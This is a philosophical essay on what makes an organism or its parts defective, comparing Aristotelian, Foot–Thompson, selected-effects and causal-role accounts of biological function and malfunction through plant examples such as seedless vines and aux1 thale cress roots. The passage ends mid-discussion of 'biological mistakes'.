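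Aristotle has a better argument, based on the order in which things develop. A builder takes each step for the sake of the next, and all of them for the sake of the finished house. Aristotle thinks that if houses grew naturally, they would go up in the same order. He then moves from builders to animals that make things without craft or planning, such as swallows building nests and spiders spinning webs, and from these to plants, which grow leaves to shade their fruit and send roots down to get nourishment. An opponent then has to explain where purposes stop between builders and plants, though the argument doesn't prove that roots are for anything.

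Aristotle thinks it absurd to deny that something has a purpose because it doesn't deliberate, since "Art does not deliberate." He seems to mean that a craft is a settled way of producing something, so a practised shipwright doesn't have to debate each stroke. He adds that if the craft of shipbuilding were in the timber, the timber would turn into ships naturally. His closest comparison for nature is a doctor who treats himself, because the source of the change and the thing that changes are the same.

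Gelber explains in *Teleological Perspectives in Aristotle's Biology* that Aristotle does not believe in a creator who assigns purposes to natural things either, or think that natures have intentions. On one influential reading, an acorn has an internal potential for becoming an oak, and its growth is for the sake of the oak because it realises that potential. Nor does Aristotle think that every feature has a purpose. An animal may need eyes to see, but their colour need not be for anything, and he regards bile as a useless residue. He does say in *Generation of Animals*, however, that the only work of plants is to produce seed, and by that standard the seedless grape fails.

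Aristotle's comparison with crafts still has a weakness. The grammarian's slip is a mistake partly because the grammarian knew how to write the word and was trying to write it, whereas a seedling has no knowledge and isn't trying to do anything. The two cases share only a process that doesn't reach its end. That may be enough for a plant to grow wrongly, but Aristotle's argument doesn't support calling it a mistake.

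Aristotle also sometimes lets frequency affect his judgment. Connell, in *Aristotle's Explanations of Monstrous Births and Deformities in Generation of Animals*, discusses a passage in which Aristotle says that monstrosities are contrary to what happens in nature for the most part, not to what happens always and necessarily. He mentions a vine that some people called "smoky", whose black grapes nobody counted as monstrous because it often bore them. If being common is enough to excuse a peculiarity, then a defect that spread to most of a species would stop being a defect.

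### The oak and this oak

The American philosopher Michael Thompson revived Aristotle's approach without this dependence on frequency. Thompson's *The Representation of Life*, first published in 1995, starts from the kind of sentence found in field guides and nature documentaries, such as "the female bobcat gives birth to two to four cubs". Thompson calls the thought behind such a sentence a natural-historical judgment. Its usual form is "the S is (or has, or does) F", where S is a kind of living thing.

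The narrator's sentences describe bobcats as a kind, not the particular animals on the screen. The film may show three cubs while the narrator says "two to four". If those cubs die of distemper, the film-maker can use another family for the summer scenes without deceiving anybody, though this would be fraud in a biography of one particular bobcat.

A natural-historical judgment can be true of a kind without being true of every member. Human beings shed their milk teeth, but some people keep a few and others have theirs knocked out in fights. A botany book that describes photosynthesis in flowering plants will list exceptions such as dodder, a parasite that feeds on other plants, but not an albino marigold seedling. Neither plant makes its own food properly, but dodders live by taking it from other plants and marigolds don't, so the dodder is healthy and the marigold is defective.

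A description of how a kind of organism lives can be true even if most members of the kind do not fit it. The mayfly breeds shortly before it dies, for example, although most mayflies die long before they breed. Lockhart and Lott (2024), in *Are life forms real?*, give another example from a book about monarch butterflies. The biologists who wrote it state that all monarchs go through five larval stages, and soon afterwards that studies have found over 90 per cent of them dying as eggs or larvae. The biologists saw no conflict, because the first statement describes the full development of a monarch and the second gives the proportion that die before completing it.

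Thompson also has a logical argument against the statistical reading. If the oak has deep roots and the oak bears acorns, it follows that the oak has deep roots and bears acorns. Claims about most trees can't be combined this way. If 60 per cent of the trees in a wood have deep roots and 60 per cent bear acorns, as few as 20 per cent may have both.

Thompson argues that nobody can tell what counts as interference with a bobcat's life without already knowing how bobcats live. He therefore rejects reading "the bobcat breeds in spring" as "every bobcat breeds in spring under normal conditions, or if nothing interferes." Cubs die if their mother leaves them and thrive if she feeds them, yet nobody would say that her milk interferes with what they would otherwise do. Caterpillars, by contrast, look after themselves from the start. The normal conditions for bobcats are therefore part of the description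 of bobcats, whereas "normally" in "water is normally a liquid" means at temperatures that suit us.

In *Natural Goodness* (2001), the British philosopher Philippa Foot used such statements to explain natural defects. The reasoning has two premises:

- Oaks have deep roots.
- This oak has shallow roots.
- So this oak is defective in its roots.

Only some statements about a kind can serve as the first premise. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping sound, but a silent heart that pumped well would not be defective, as Millum (2006) explains in *Natural Goodness and Natural Evil*. Foot therefore requires the feature to play a part in the life of the kind, which for plants and animals means development, self-maintenance or reproduction. Roots meet this requirement because they hold the tree up and draw in water, but Foot thinks the blue patch on a blue tit's head does not.

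Neither premise mentions what anybody wants. Foot, like Geach, was arguing partly against philosophers who took "good" to commend things. Land reports in *Natural Goodness in Philippa Foot (1920–2010)* that Foot thought they would have to explain some judgments about organisms by asking what one should choose if one were such an organism. She found this absurd, and it is hard to see how "good roots" could be advice to people, since they cannot become oaks.

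Even in a deep-rooted kind, deeper roots aren't always better. Millum makes the same point about speed in deer. Longer legs and less fat would make a deer faster, but it would have smaller energy reserves or take longer to grow up, so a deer in good condition is only as fast as suits a deer's life. The standard also differs from what would be best if one could redesign the species. Gelber mentions a slender octopus with one row of suckers where other octopuses have two. A second row would presumably help it grip, but Aristotle does not count the single row as a defect, since an animal that long and thin has room for only one.

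Thompson's account also helps with Lenman's one-day-old tiger. Natural-historical judgments include the order of events in a life, such as what happens in infancy or in spring, so a newborn tiger is judged only against what newborn tigers are like. Similarly, a dandelion's stalk commonly lies down after flowering while the seeds ripen, then rises again to release them into the wind. A stalk lying flat on waste ground is therefore healthy at one stage and defective at another, regardless of what anyone wants from it.

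A plant can also do badly without being defective. Lott imagines an elephant at the bottom of the Indian Ocean. Its lungs are sound, but it can't breathe there. Similarly, nothing need be wrong with the bean seedling if it is growing sideways because it has come up under a paving stone. The seedling is defective if it grows sideways in open soil because it can't respond to gravity.

### Does the standard need a history?

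Millum accepts that traits have functions but thinks Foot has the wrong account of them. Foot tells us to ask what part a trait plays in the life of its kind, and often this isn't obvious. A stag's antlers might be for fighting off predators, fighting other stags, or both. Aristotle thought leaves were for shading fruit. Millum complains that neither Foot nor Thompson seriously explains how to find out which answer is right.

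Millum proposes that a trait's function is its selected effect, the effect that explains why natural selection favoured it. Biologists can sometimes test claims about what a trait was selected for. In many species of crickets and their relatives, the katydids, males give their mates a packet of food. The packet might have evolved as an investment in the young or as a way to make mating last longer. Researchers traced its origins through the family tree and compared its size with the amount of sperm transferred. They found that in most of the crickets its function was to prolong mating. Millum adds that evolution explains why living things have functions at all, which Foot takes for granted.

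Foot and Thompson had already rejected this approach, arguing that a statement about how oaks live is about oaks now, not their ancestors. Millum replies that one can combine past and present by defining a function as an adaptation that is still useful. He thinks Foot and Thompson assume, without showing, that a claim about function can't be a claim about history.

Lockhart and Lott defend Foot by separating what a part does in an organism's life from how the part came to exist. William Harvey's statement that the heart's chief function is to pump blood would have been true whether God had made hearts or they had arisen naturally. They argue that working biologists ask Foot's question too, and cite a 2023 article about a protein mesh that supports the membrane of pigs' red blood cells. If a disease ruined this mesh in 99 per cent of domestic pigs, the researchers would have no reason to retract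 what they wrote about its structure and function.

The Harvey example shows that people can know what a heart is for without knowing where hearts came from, but history may still be relevant to why pumping is the heart's function. Similarly, people knew a great deal about water before they knew that it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. Lockhart and Lott allow that an evolutionary account is a serious attempt to say what makes Harvey's statement true. So Millum's objection challenges Foot's explanation of natural standards more than their existence. The oak with shallow roots is defective on both Foot's account and the evolutionary one, and neither account refers to what people want from oaks.

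Cultivated plants are a problem for both accounts. Growers have taken cuttings from seedless vines for generations because the fruit has no seeds. If a trait gets its function from the reason its earlier copies spread, seedlessness may have a function, one that depends on what people like to eat. Foot can't easily avoid this result either, because seedlessness now helps the vine reproduce, much as bright petals help a flower by attracting insects.

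### Who picks the kind?

Part of the difficulty is that the vine belongs to several kinds. As a grapevine, it ought to have seeds. As a member of its own variety, it is as it should be, since every vine of that variety bears seedless fruit and comes from a cutting. As a table grape, it is better without seeds. If people are free to choose among these kinds, they seem to be choosing the standard too, and the plant's own standard starts to look like the gardener's.

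Crane and Sandler (2017), in *Natural, Artifactual, and Moral Goodness*, support one part of this worry. They hold that there are several legitimate ways of sorting organisms into species, which suit different interests and explanatory projects. Tim Lewens makes a related point, which Lockhart and Lott discuss at length. He finds it unclear what makes it true that a kind lives one way rather than another, since neither statistics nor evolutionary history is supposed to settle the matter. He grants that we have to think of organisms as members of such kinds, but suggests that we may be projecting the kinds onto nature.

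Lockhart and Lott reply with an argument from Thompson. To recognise something as alive, we have to see it as doing what living things do, such as feeding or reproducing. But we can't tell which of these is happening from chemistry and physics alone. Cell division is how an amoeba reproduces, but in a horse it maintains the body. We can tell the difference only by knowing how amoebas and horses live, so we can't describe a living thing first and then decide whether to assign it to a kind.

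Thompson illustrates this with an imaginary duplicate of himself that forms by pure accident. Its limbs are just like his arms, but they could be described as weak arms, deformed legs or mutilated wings, and the creature might or might not be missing a tail. Thompson thinks none of these descriptions is correct, because the duplicate belongs to no kind, and that it isn't even alive. Plants do belong to kinds, and anyone who calls one part of a vine a root and another a fruit is already relying on some view of how vines live.

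The argument rules out "table grape" as a source of the plant's own standard, because the term describes what people do with the berries, not how the plant feeds, grows or reproduces. But the argument leaves open whether the standard comes from the species or the variety. The half-formed seeds don't settle this, even though they look like an interrupted process. Unborn baleen whales grow tooth buds that disappear before birth, and nobody thinks the whales are defective for having no teeth. It may be unsettled whether the seedless vine is a damaged grapevine or a sound plant of a new sort that lives with human help. If so, whether the vine is defective has no definite answer until somebody specifies which of the two is meant.

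That would be a modest concession. The dandelion on waste ground has no breeder, and it has no alternative way of life that would make its condition at seeding time healthy. Even with the grape, the open question is how to describe the life of the vine, not whether anyone enjoys the fruit. A vine with fire-scorched leaves is in poor condition under either classification.

### Oaks, toasters and guide dogs

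Foot thought natural goodness belonged only to living things and their parts. Crane and Sandler think it is less distinctive than she claimed. Like Thomson, they say we judge both organisms and artifacts as members of a kind, which they call "kind evaluation". "This oak has bad roots" would then have the same form as "this toaster has a bad element", and only the source of the standard would differ.

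A sentence from a kitchen shop's catalogue, such as "The bread knife has a toothed edge", gives some support to this view. It would still be true if the factory made many smooth ones by mistake, and together with the fact that a particular knife came out smooth, it implies that the knife is defective. So if Thompson's sentences are peculiar to living things, the reason can't be that their truth doesn't depend on statistics.

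One can accept all this and still defend the main part of Foot's account, because the plant's standard and the gardener's have different sources. Crane and Sandler say that artifacts don't perform actions, so their functions have to depend on what designers and users intend and expect. The parts of a plant or an animal do something for the organism itself, whereas the teeth on a bread knife do nothing for the knife. Gelber describes how Aristotle explained the eyelids of birds of prey. These birds hunt from a height and need sharp sight, which he believed required moist eyes. He thought moist eyes were easily injured and that the lids were there to protect them. His physiology may be poor, but every step concerns what the bird needs to live as it does.

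Crane and Sandler's view also accounts well for cases where both sources of standards apply to one organism. They treat guide dogs, one of Thomson's examples, much like toasters. A dog that bolts after every cat is a bad guide dog but may still be a sound dog. Likewise, the tree against the wall is a poor wall-trained pear but a healthy pear tree, so a gardener who calls it poor and a botanist who calls it healthy don't disagree. Foot ultimately wanted to show that moral goodness is natural goodness in the human will. Crane and Sandler reject that step because they trace moral standards to yet another source.

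Crane and Sandler also speak more freely about the "ends" of plants than Foot, who hesitated to attribute ends to things that are not literally trying to do anything. They use "end" to mean only a way that something is supposed to be, or something that it is supposed to do. A seedling can miss an end in this sense without having tried to reach it. Aristotle's argument requires only this sense, since he never claimed that plants were trying.

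## Whether natural selection can supply a standard

Millum's proposal that a trait's function is its selected effect draws on a theory that the philosophers Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the early 1980s. Foot assumed that roots are for something and asked what follows. Millikan and Neander wanted to explain, in terms a biologist could accept, how a root could be for anything. If they are right, a dandelion on waste ground has a standard that does not depend on a gardener or a designer.

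### What past roots did

A dandelion's root holds the plant in place and draws up water. Among the ancestors of today's dandelions, plants whose roots did this well left more offspring, and their offspring inherited similar roots. Dandelions now have such roots partly because earlier roots did these things, and according to selected-effects theorists, that makes anchoring the plant and drawing up water the root's function. Roots also feed voles and crack tarmac, but those effects don't explain why dandelions have roots, so on this view they aren't functions.

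Justin Garson, who defends the theory in *Functions and Populations* (2024), uses zebras to show what it explains. Biologists say that zebras have stripes because stripes keep biting flies away. But stripes can keep flies away only once a zebra has them, so it is puzzling how this effect could explain its cause. Flies avoided earlier striped zebras, which therefore left more offspring than stripeless ones. This is partly why zebras have stripes today.

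On this theory, a trait's function depends entirely on its history, so a root can have a function that its present condition prevents it from performing. Garson compares having a function to being a sibling or an igneous rock, since these too depend on where something came from.

The theory also distinguishes a trait's function from its frequency, as Thompson did by other means. About one in a hundred male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, looks like a female. Garson holds that this disguise has a function even though nearly all male ruffs lack it, because selection can maintain a trait at a low frequency.

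Thale cress, a small weed that plant geneticists often study, provides a good example of a root that can't do what it is for. In a healthy seedling, heavy grains of starch sink to the bottom of certain cells in the root tip. If the root lies on its side, the grains settle on its new underside, and the plant sends more of the growth hormone auxin along that side. In roots, the extra auxin slows growth, so the upper side lengthens faster and the root curves down. Seedlings of a mutant strain called *aux1* lack a working version of a protein that carries auxin into cells. Their grains sink as usual, but auxin does not build up where it should, and the roots wander in all directions.

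Roots that turned downward reached water and held plants upright, so plants with such roots left more descendants. An *aux1* root therefore fails at something it is for, even on a laboratory dish with all the water it needs. The roots of another thale cress strain, which makes no starch, do turn downward, but slowly. They respond poorly, much as a poor knife still cuts.

Theorists usually add that the selection has to be recent, because traits can outlive their usefulness. Many dandelions set seed without pollination but still produce bright yellow flowers, presumably because insects visited the flowers of their distant ancestors. If attracting insects has brought these dandelions no advantage for a very long time, a flower that attracts none isn't malfunctioning. No precise cutoff separates recent selection from old, so the theory will leave some cases undecided.

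### What a root contributes now

In 1975, Robert Cummins proposed a different account of functions, in which a part's function is its contribution to something a larger system can do. To explain how a plant gets water to its leaves, a botanist describes how roots take water in, how vessels carry it and how evaporation from the leaves pulls it upward. Each part's function is its role in this explanation, and the botanist can give it without knowing how the parts evolved.

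Malfunction is harder to define on this account. An *aux1* root contributes nothing to its seedling's capacity to send roots downward, because the seedling has no such capacity. The root therefore seems to have no function to fail at, and the plant seems only to work differently from others. Garson makes the same point about a crushed kneecap. If a kneecap's function is just the movement its shape allows, then a crushed kneecap has changed shape and now allows different movements, but it has not failed at its function.

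A follower of Cummins could compare the mutant with the many thale cress plants whose roots do turn downward. But that again makes frequency the standard, so if a disease ruined this response in nearly every plant, the diseased plants would count as working properly.

Causal-role theories also seem to allow too many functions. Ed Brandon, reviewing Paul Sheldon Davies's book *Norms of Nature* in 2001, gives the example of heart sounds, which contribute to a larger system of medical care by helping doctors with diagnosis. Few people would call making these sounds a function of the heart. Davies, who prefers Cummins's approach, answers that only systems with several levels of organisation give their parts functions. The water cycle lacks these levels, so clouds don't have the function of watering plants. Nor does Uranus have the function of disturbing Neptune's orbit. Brandon notes that this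 still leaves a great many functions, since so much of the world has levels of organisation.

However, Davies has a good reason for keeping causal roles. Biologists have to work out what a trait does before they can investigate whether selection favoured it for doing that. Brandon imagines visitors who find a completely alien form of life in which every specimen has begun to malfunction. They could not tell what the parts were for. They would do better with a blind cave animal, because it has structures where related animals have eyes.

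This shows that people need to know about causal roles to discover functions, not that functions are causal roles. Garson, following Neander, thinks biologists use "function" in two senses. In the first, which is Cummins's, a function is any activity that a structure makes possible. In the second, functions differ from side effects, and functioning differs from malfunctioning. A botanist can use the first sense to explain how water rises through a stem and still need the second to say what is wrong with the mutant.

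### Davies's argument against malfunction

Selection more easily explains facts about populations than facts about individuals. Matthen, in *Millikan's Historical Kinds*, illustrates this with a distinction from Elliott Sober. Suppose tigers once came in striped and plain varieties, and the plain ones starved because their prey could see them coming. This explains why most tigers are striped, but arguably not why a particular tiger, Benji, is striped. He inherited his stripes from his parents and would have done so whatever happened to the plain tigers.

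Garson agrees with Sober, but replies that biologists who talk about the function of stripes want to explain the population anyway. But "this root is malfunctioning" is a claim about a single root. To support it with the history of thale cress, a selected-effects theorist has to show that this root belongs to the type that has the function. Davies argues that a root that can't perform the function does not belong to that type.

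His argument relies on how selection works, and the peppered moth is a convenient illustration. When soot blackened the trees around Manchester in the nineteenth century, birds could easily see pale moths on the bark but overlooked dark ones, and dark moths came to dominate. Selection did not favour wing colour in general. It favoured one variant, dark wings, over another. Davies applies the same reasoning to every selected function. For roots that turn downward, the argument is as follows:

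- Selection favoured roots that could turn downward over roots that could not.
- The type of root with this selected function is therefore the successful variant, which consists of roots with that capacity.
- The standard set by past success applies only to members of that type.
- An *aux1* root lacks the capacity, so it is not a member.
- So the standard does not apply to the *aux1* root, and the root cannot malfunction.

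Davies rejects the response that "root" should cover every root, including the useless ones. He thinks this makes the history false, because roots that grew in random directions did not help their plants. Theorists can't use "root" to mean only the successful variant when they tell the history and then all roots when they draw the conclusion. He extends the argument to damage. In his view, a heart that loses the ability to pump no longer belongs to the type whose function is pumping, so it can't fail at that function.

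This extension goes further than the argument allows. In a reply to Davies, Ema Sullivan-Bissett points out that a heart that pumped for sixty years began life with the favoured capacity. Even if a trait needs the capacity to join the type, the history of selection doesn't imply that the trait must keep it to remain a member. A seedling whose root tip has rotted could therefore have a malfunctioning root. But this reply doesn't cover the *aux1* root, which has never been able to respond to gravity, and defects present from the start are among the clearest cases that a theory of malfunction should cover.

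Franssen, who defined malfunctioning tools by users' reasons, has criticised a different part of Davies's argument, the claim that the history is false if "root" includes failures. For selection to favour a type of trait because of what it does, its members only need to do it on average. Aspirin sells because it relieves headaches, although some tablets don't relieve any, and those tablets are still aspirin. This objection is strong, but it leaves open how bad a root can be and still count as a root.

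Sullivan-Bissett tries to answer that question by changing the conditions for membership. On her account, a trait belongs to a functional kind, such as heart or root, if it meets two conditions:

- It has a physical structure within a certain range, which includes defective versions as well as working ones.
- It has the right causal connection to at least one earlier trait that had a structure in that range, had whatever properties made it able to do the job, and owed its success under selection to doing it.

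Both conditions are necessary. A person's lungs come from ancestors who had hearts, but they have the wrong structure to be hearts. Thompson's accidental duplicate of himself might have an organ with exactly the structure of a heart, but the duplicate would have no ancestors, so on this theory its organ would not be for pumping blood.

Sullivan-Bissett suggests that the range of structures depends on how genes build the trait. Her main example is Holt-Oram syndrome, in which mutations in a single gene, TBX5, deform the arms and hands and often leave a hole in the wall between the two sides of the heart. The affected heart is close enough to the hearts of earlier generations, in development and structure, to be a malfunctioning heart, whereas a formless lump of tissue in the same place would not be a heart.

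The mutant root fits this account well. It is still a root because it has a root cap and root hairs, grows from the lower end of the embryo, and descends from roots that turned downward. It malfunctions because a change in one gene has disabled its gravity response.

The weak point is the range. Sullivan-Bissett describes it as covering whatever counts as a "reasonable attempt" at a working trait. She says this is a metaphor, since selection doesn't attempt anything, and that biology will determine the range in each case. But selection never favoured roots for failing to respond to gravity, so a record of which variants did well won't by itself place such roots within the range. They count as within it because they resemble successful roots in their origin and development, and someone has to decide how much resemblance is enough.

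That makes the range vague at the edges, as it is for kinds of tool, but vagueness about lumps of tissue is no reason to doubt that the *aux1* root is a root. Botanists identify roots by where and how they grow, not by whether they turn downward, and Davies gives no good reason why a standard should apply only to things that can already meet it. Sullivan-Bissett's account therefore answers the charge that selected-effects theorists contradict themselves.

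Not everyone who bases function on natural selection thinks the account needs to allow for malfunction, however. Millikan has come to think that true malfunction is rare, if it happens at all, because most defective organs developed in conditions different from those in which their ancestors succeeded. Sullivan-Bissett imagines radiation that alters how an embryo's genes work, so that its heart can't pump without help. Both agree that the heart's job is to pump, but Sullivan-Bissett considers it a malfunctioning heart, while for Millikan it fails to do its job because it developed in the wrong conditions.

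### Can history tell a root what to do?

Davies also objects that even if the *aux1* root does belong with the roots that turned downward, their success doesn't mean that this root is *supposed* to turn downward too. New conditions of membership can't answer this objection. A family may be large because its members prospered as bakers for six generations, but it doesn't follow that the youngest child ought to bake. Davies thinks people confuse a norm with an expectation. They have seen many hearts pump, so they expect the next one to pump as well, and when it doesn't, they talk as if it had broken a rule.

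The explanation from expectations doesn't fit the *aux1* mutant. A botanist who has worked with it for years expects its roots to wander, and would suspect a mislabelled seed packet if they grew straight down, but she still calls their response to gravity defective.

In answer to the question about "supposed to", Garson says he calls functions normative only in the sense that a trait with a function can fail to perform it, not in the sense that the trait has a duty or a reason to perform it. He still thinks the possibility of failure is indispensable, because much of medical research documents how parts of the body fail to do what they are for, and that research would make no sense if no part could fail.

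This makes the example of the bakers much less persuasive. The youngest child has a choice, so telling her that she ought to bake is advice, whereas a claim about how a root ought to grow doesn't advise the root. Garson's norms are formal ones in Finlay's sense, so they need not give anyone a reason.

The possibility of failure isn't enough to set a standard, though, because there are many things the *aux1* root fails to do, and most of them aren't errors. Its failure to turn downward counts as an error because turning downward is part of the reason thale cress has the roots it has. So the deflated sense of "normative" still needs the history of selection to single out one standard.

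The American philosopher John Searle denied that a history of natural selection can supply a standard. In *The Construction of Social Reality* (1995), he argued that nature contains causes but no functions until somebody assigns them. Scientists discovered that the heart pumps blood and that pumping keeps the animal alive. When they call pumping the heart's function, he thought, they add something they did not discover, because they already value survival. On his view, if people cared above all about glorifying God with thumping noises, thumping would be the heart's function, and the loudest heart would be the best. Searle accepted that philosophers can define "function" as a technical term by causal history, but he thought this definition would leave out the normative part of the word's ordinary meaning.

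The French philosopher Georges Canguilhem had made a related claim about disease. Veit (2021), in *Biological normativity*, quotes him as holding that there is no objective pathology, and that people extend the idea of disease from their own suffering to dogs and bees through a kind of sympathy. Plants don't fit this view easily, because a botanist who finds a fault in a root's hormone transport doesn't seem to be imagining how the root feels.

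Searle's view is harder to test in this way, since he could say that the botanist values the survival of plants without feeling for them. A gardener digging out bindweed does not value its survival, but she can see that one of its roots has failed to take hold, and be glad of it. Searle could reply that she has temporarily adopted the plant's point of view. But which effects of earlier roots helped bindweed spread is a matter of fact, and she would be wrong about it if she said that the roots' function is to annoy gardeners. On Searle's view, then, her supposed assignment of a function adds only her willingness to use this fact as a standard.

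Against Searle, Garson holds that functions are as independent of minds as mass or gravity, even where minds took part in the selection. Botanists have kept the *aux1* strain of thale cress going for decades because its roots do not respond to gravity, so if deliberate breeding can give a trait a function, not responding to gravity may now be a function of those roots. Garson would not regard this as absurd, since he accepts that selection processes can give a trait conflicting functions. He cites sexual aggression in water striders, a pond insect, which selection among individuals may favour while selection among groups works against it. A mutant root could then fail by the standard of its wild ancestors and succeed by that of the laboratory, and both standards would rest on facts about its past.

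A more serious difficulty is that things other than organisms also undergo something like selection. Garson's version of the theory makes this worse, because he gives functions to things that outlast their rivals, not only to those that leave more copies. He wants to include brain cells, which don't reproduce but can survive because of what they do while others die off. Critics have raised the example of rocks on a beach, where the soft ones wear away and the hard ones remain. On his version, hardness seems to acquire the function of resisting erosion, and a hard rock that eroded anyway would be malfunctioning.

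Garson first replied that selection happens only in populations whose members affect one another's chances, and that one rock's erosion doesn't affect the next rock. Neander then suggested a pile of rocks grinding together in the waves. When Garson required that members interact with many others, not only their neighbours, other critics offered rockfalls and a machine for tumbling stones. He now accepts that his theory needs substantial revision. Requiring reproduction doesn't remove the problem, because some clay crystals may undergo a form of natural selection, and Kenneth Schaffner described a machine that happens to copy smooth ball bearings more often than rough ones.

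Pierrick Bourrat suggests letting the rocks have functions and treating them as an uninteresting case. Garson refuses because biologists don't talk about rocks that way, and a definition of function should fit what biologists call functions, just as a definition of water should fit what chemists call water. This is reasonable, but it is a concession, because if the stones that survive a tumbler have no standard as stones, then past success at lasting or multiplying is not enough to create one. Something about roots besides their history has to matter. One obvious candidate is that a root is part of a living thing, the starting point of Foot's account of natural defects.

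### Pale seedlings and four ways of going wrong

There is nothing wrong with a bean that sprouts in a dark cupboard, though it looks much sicker than an *aux1* seedling. Its stem is long, thin and almost white, and its leaves stay small and folded. Beans normally sprout underground, where green leaves would be useless and would tear on the way up. A seedling in the dark therefore uses its stored food to lengthen its stem and keeps the growing tip bent in a hook that protects it from the soil. When it reaches the light, the stem grows more slowly and the leaves open and turn green.

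Some mutant thale cress seedlings grow a short stem and spread their seed leaves in complete darkness, as if they were in the sun. On a dish they look sturdier than their healthy neighbours, but under soil they would open their leaves before reaching the surface. One has to know what growth in the dark is for to tell which seedling is defective.

The bean in the cupboard will still starve if nobody opens the door. In *Biological Criteria of Disease*, Matthewson and Griffiths (2017) offer a way to describe such cases. They hold that biology has two sources of normativity, which together give four ways for things to go wrong for an organism. Veit explains that one source is the history of selection and the other is fitness, roughly an organism's success in leaving descendants.

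*A mechanism fails.* Matthewson and Griffiths give the example of a strain of mouse that becomes obese because its receptors for leptin, a hormone that controls hunger, are faulty. The *aux1* seedling and the mutant that opens its leaves in the dark also belong in this category.

*The mechanism works, but in an environment it did not evolve for.* Male glow-worms near human settlements can't find mates because of artificial light. Astronauts have grown healthy thale cress in orbit, where starch grains don't sink and roots can't detect which way is down. The roots may wander rather like those of an *aux1* seedling on Earth, but the plant would respond to gravity if there were any.

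*The environment is familiar but harsh.* A monkey flower on poor ground flowers early and produces fewer seeds than others of its kind. Its ancestors did the same in such places, and it produces as many seeds as it can there. A bean seed buried too deep is a similar case, since some seeds have always landed too deep.

A normally reliable response can turn out badly. A young water flea grows defensive spikes if its mother encountered many predators, but the spikes are a waste if the predators then disappear. Similarly, many plants detect neighbours by the light that leaves reflect, and grow tall and thin to get above them. If a gardener then removes the neighbours, the plants are left with weak stems for no benefit. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* treats getting things wrong as entirely separate from malfunction.

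Growing long in the dark helped earlier beans because there was light a few centimetres above them. The bean in the cupboard has no such light to reach, so one could say that its environment is wrong. One could also say that the bean responded to darkness as a sign of soil overhead, and that the sign was misleading. Veit notes that Matthewson and Griffiths don't intend their four ways to exclude one another, so both descriptions can apply. On either description, the bean's growth mechanism is sound.

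Peter Schwartz objects that something can go wrong *for* an organism without anything being wrong *with* it, and he accepts only the failure of a mechanism as a condition for disease. He suspects that the other three are just ways of speaking. Veit replies that vague or metaphorical language can still be scientific if scientists use it successfully. This may answer Schwartz's suspicion, but it doesn't answer his distinction. The seedlings support that distinction, because a grower can cure a pale bean by putting it on a windowsill, but an *aux1* mutant's roots won't respond to gravity wherever she puts it.

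Matthewson and Griffiths could accept this and keep their list, since they want a minimum condition for pathology. They require either a failure to produce a selected effect or a loss of fitness. But almost every dandelion would have produced more seeds in slightly better soil, so almost every dandelion would count as diseased if any loss of fitness were enough. They recognise the problem and suggest a statistical cut-off like the one in Christopher Boorse's theory of disease, which compares an organism with what is typical for its species, age and sex.

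That brings frequency back in, and with it a difficulty that they raise against Boorse. Lice can infest an entire population for generations, and the typical animal then has lice. *Evolution, dysfunction and disease* (2018), by the same two philosophers, defends the selected-effects account of dysfunction against Boorse's. The *aux1* root needs no frequency cut-off, since it would be unable to do what roots evolved to do even if every thale cress plant carried the mutation.

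## The difference between a failure, a malfunction and a mistake

We can say that something is wrong with an *aux1* seedling, or that a bean in a dark cupboard is in the wrong place, without implying that the plant itself has got anything wrong. But people do say that living things make mistakes, as when a frog aims badly and its tongue misses an insect by a few millimetres, or a cat pounces on a shrew as if it were a mouse and promptly spits it out. In *Biological Mistakes*, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2026), a team of philosophers and scientists mostly at the University of Reading, take such talk literally. They argue that living things of every sort are liable to make mistakes, while electrons never do.

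Oderberg, Hill and colleagues reserve the word "mistake" for errors that consist in something the organism does. If a meteorite wiped out the dinosaurs, the dinosaurs didn't get anything wrong. The team calls this a mere failure, because it only happened to them. Starving where there is no food is another example. A mere failure need not be bad luck, since an animal with a weak immune system may catch a predictable infection. In *To Err Is (Not Only) Human*, a short summary of the theory, being hit on the head by an unexpected rock is a mere failure, while trying to eat a rock is a mistake.

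Each can cause the other. Someone dizzy from being hit by a rock may walk off a cliff, and someone texting may walk in front of a car.

A malfunction is different again because it lies in the thing's own condition, as it does with tools. Oderberg, Hill and colleagues (2025), in *Getting it Wrong*, count disease and damage to parts as examples. A malfunction can coincide with a mere failure, as when a parasite damages an animal's organs, or with a mistake. *Biological mistake theory and the question of function* gives the example of a colour-blind person who confuses two colours, where it is hard to separate the faulty eyes from the wrong answer.

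### The definition in parts

The formal definition is about actions by a "system", which can be an organism, a part of one, such as a cell, or a group, such as a flock of birds. In plain words, an action is a mistake if it threatens the correct function of the system itself, of one of its parts or members, or of a larger whole that it belongs to, in the environment it is in. Oderberg and colleagues explain the main terms as follows:

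- *Correct function* means acting effectively in one's environment, which includes at least surviving, staying healthy and reproducing. The team takes no side on whether natural selection or something else gives particular traits their functions.
- An action *threatens* a function if it departs from that function, or would do so if nothing mitigated it.
- An action *departs* from a function if it causes a state of affairs inconsistent with it.
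- *Mitigating* an action means breaking the causal link between the action and that state of affairs.
- The *environment* is the place and time in which the system can act and be acted on. It can be inside the body.

A deer that steps in front of a car has therefore made a mistake even if the driver brakes in time, because only the braking prevented an injury. The clause about larger wholes covers a human liver enzyme that binds to antifreeze when someone drinks it and begins turning it into poisons. Doctors can give the patient alcohol, which competes with the antifreeze for the enzyme. According to the team's summary, both the drinker and the enzyme made a mistake, although the enzyme was working perfectly.

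The team sets no threshold for how serious a threat must be. Walking down the street carries some risk, but they don't want to count every walk as a mistake. Oderberg (2025), in *What is Life?*, grants that there is no sharp line between mistakes and general risk, and that a deer heading towards a road doesn't begin to go wrong at an exact distance from it.

Taken literally, the definition covers too much. In autumn, an oak seals off and drops its own leaves, which threatens the function of its parts. Many agaves flower once, after years of growth, and then die, so their flowering is inconsistent with their survival. Yet both plants are doing what they should. *Getting it Wrong* suggests assessing an organism's goals together. An animal that finds so much food that it becomes too fat to attract a mate has got something wrong overall, even though each meal was a success. By the same reasoning,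 flowering is right for an agave overall, even though the plant then dies. But judging this requires knowing how agaves live, so the definition depends on an account like Foot's or the selected-effects theory for its standard. Oderberg and colleagues accept this, and leave the source of biological standards for other work.

### The hen and the golf ball

A broody hen, one that is ready to hatch eggs, will keep sitting on a golf ball. This is convenient for farmers, who use it to settle hens that have no eggs of their own. But the hen is trying to hatch something that will never hatch, and if all hens habitually did this, they would soon die out.

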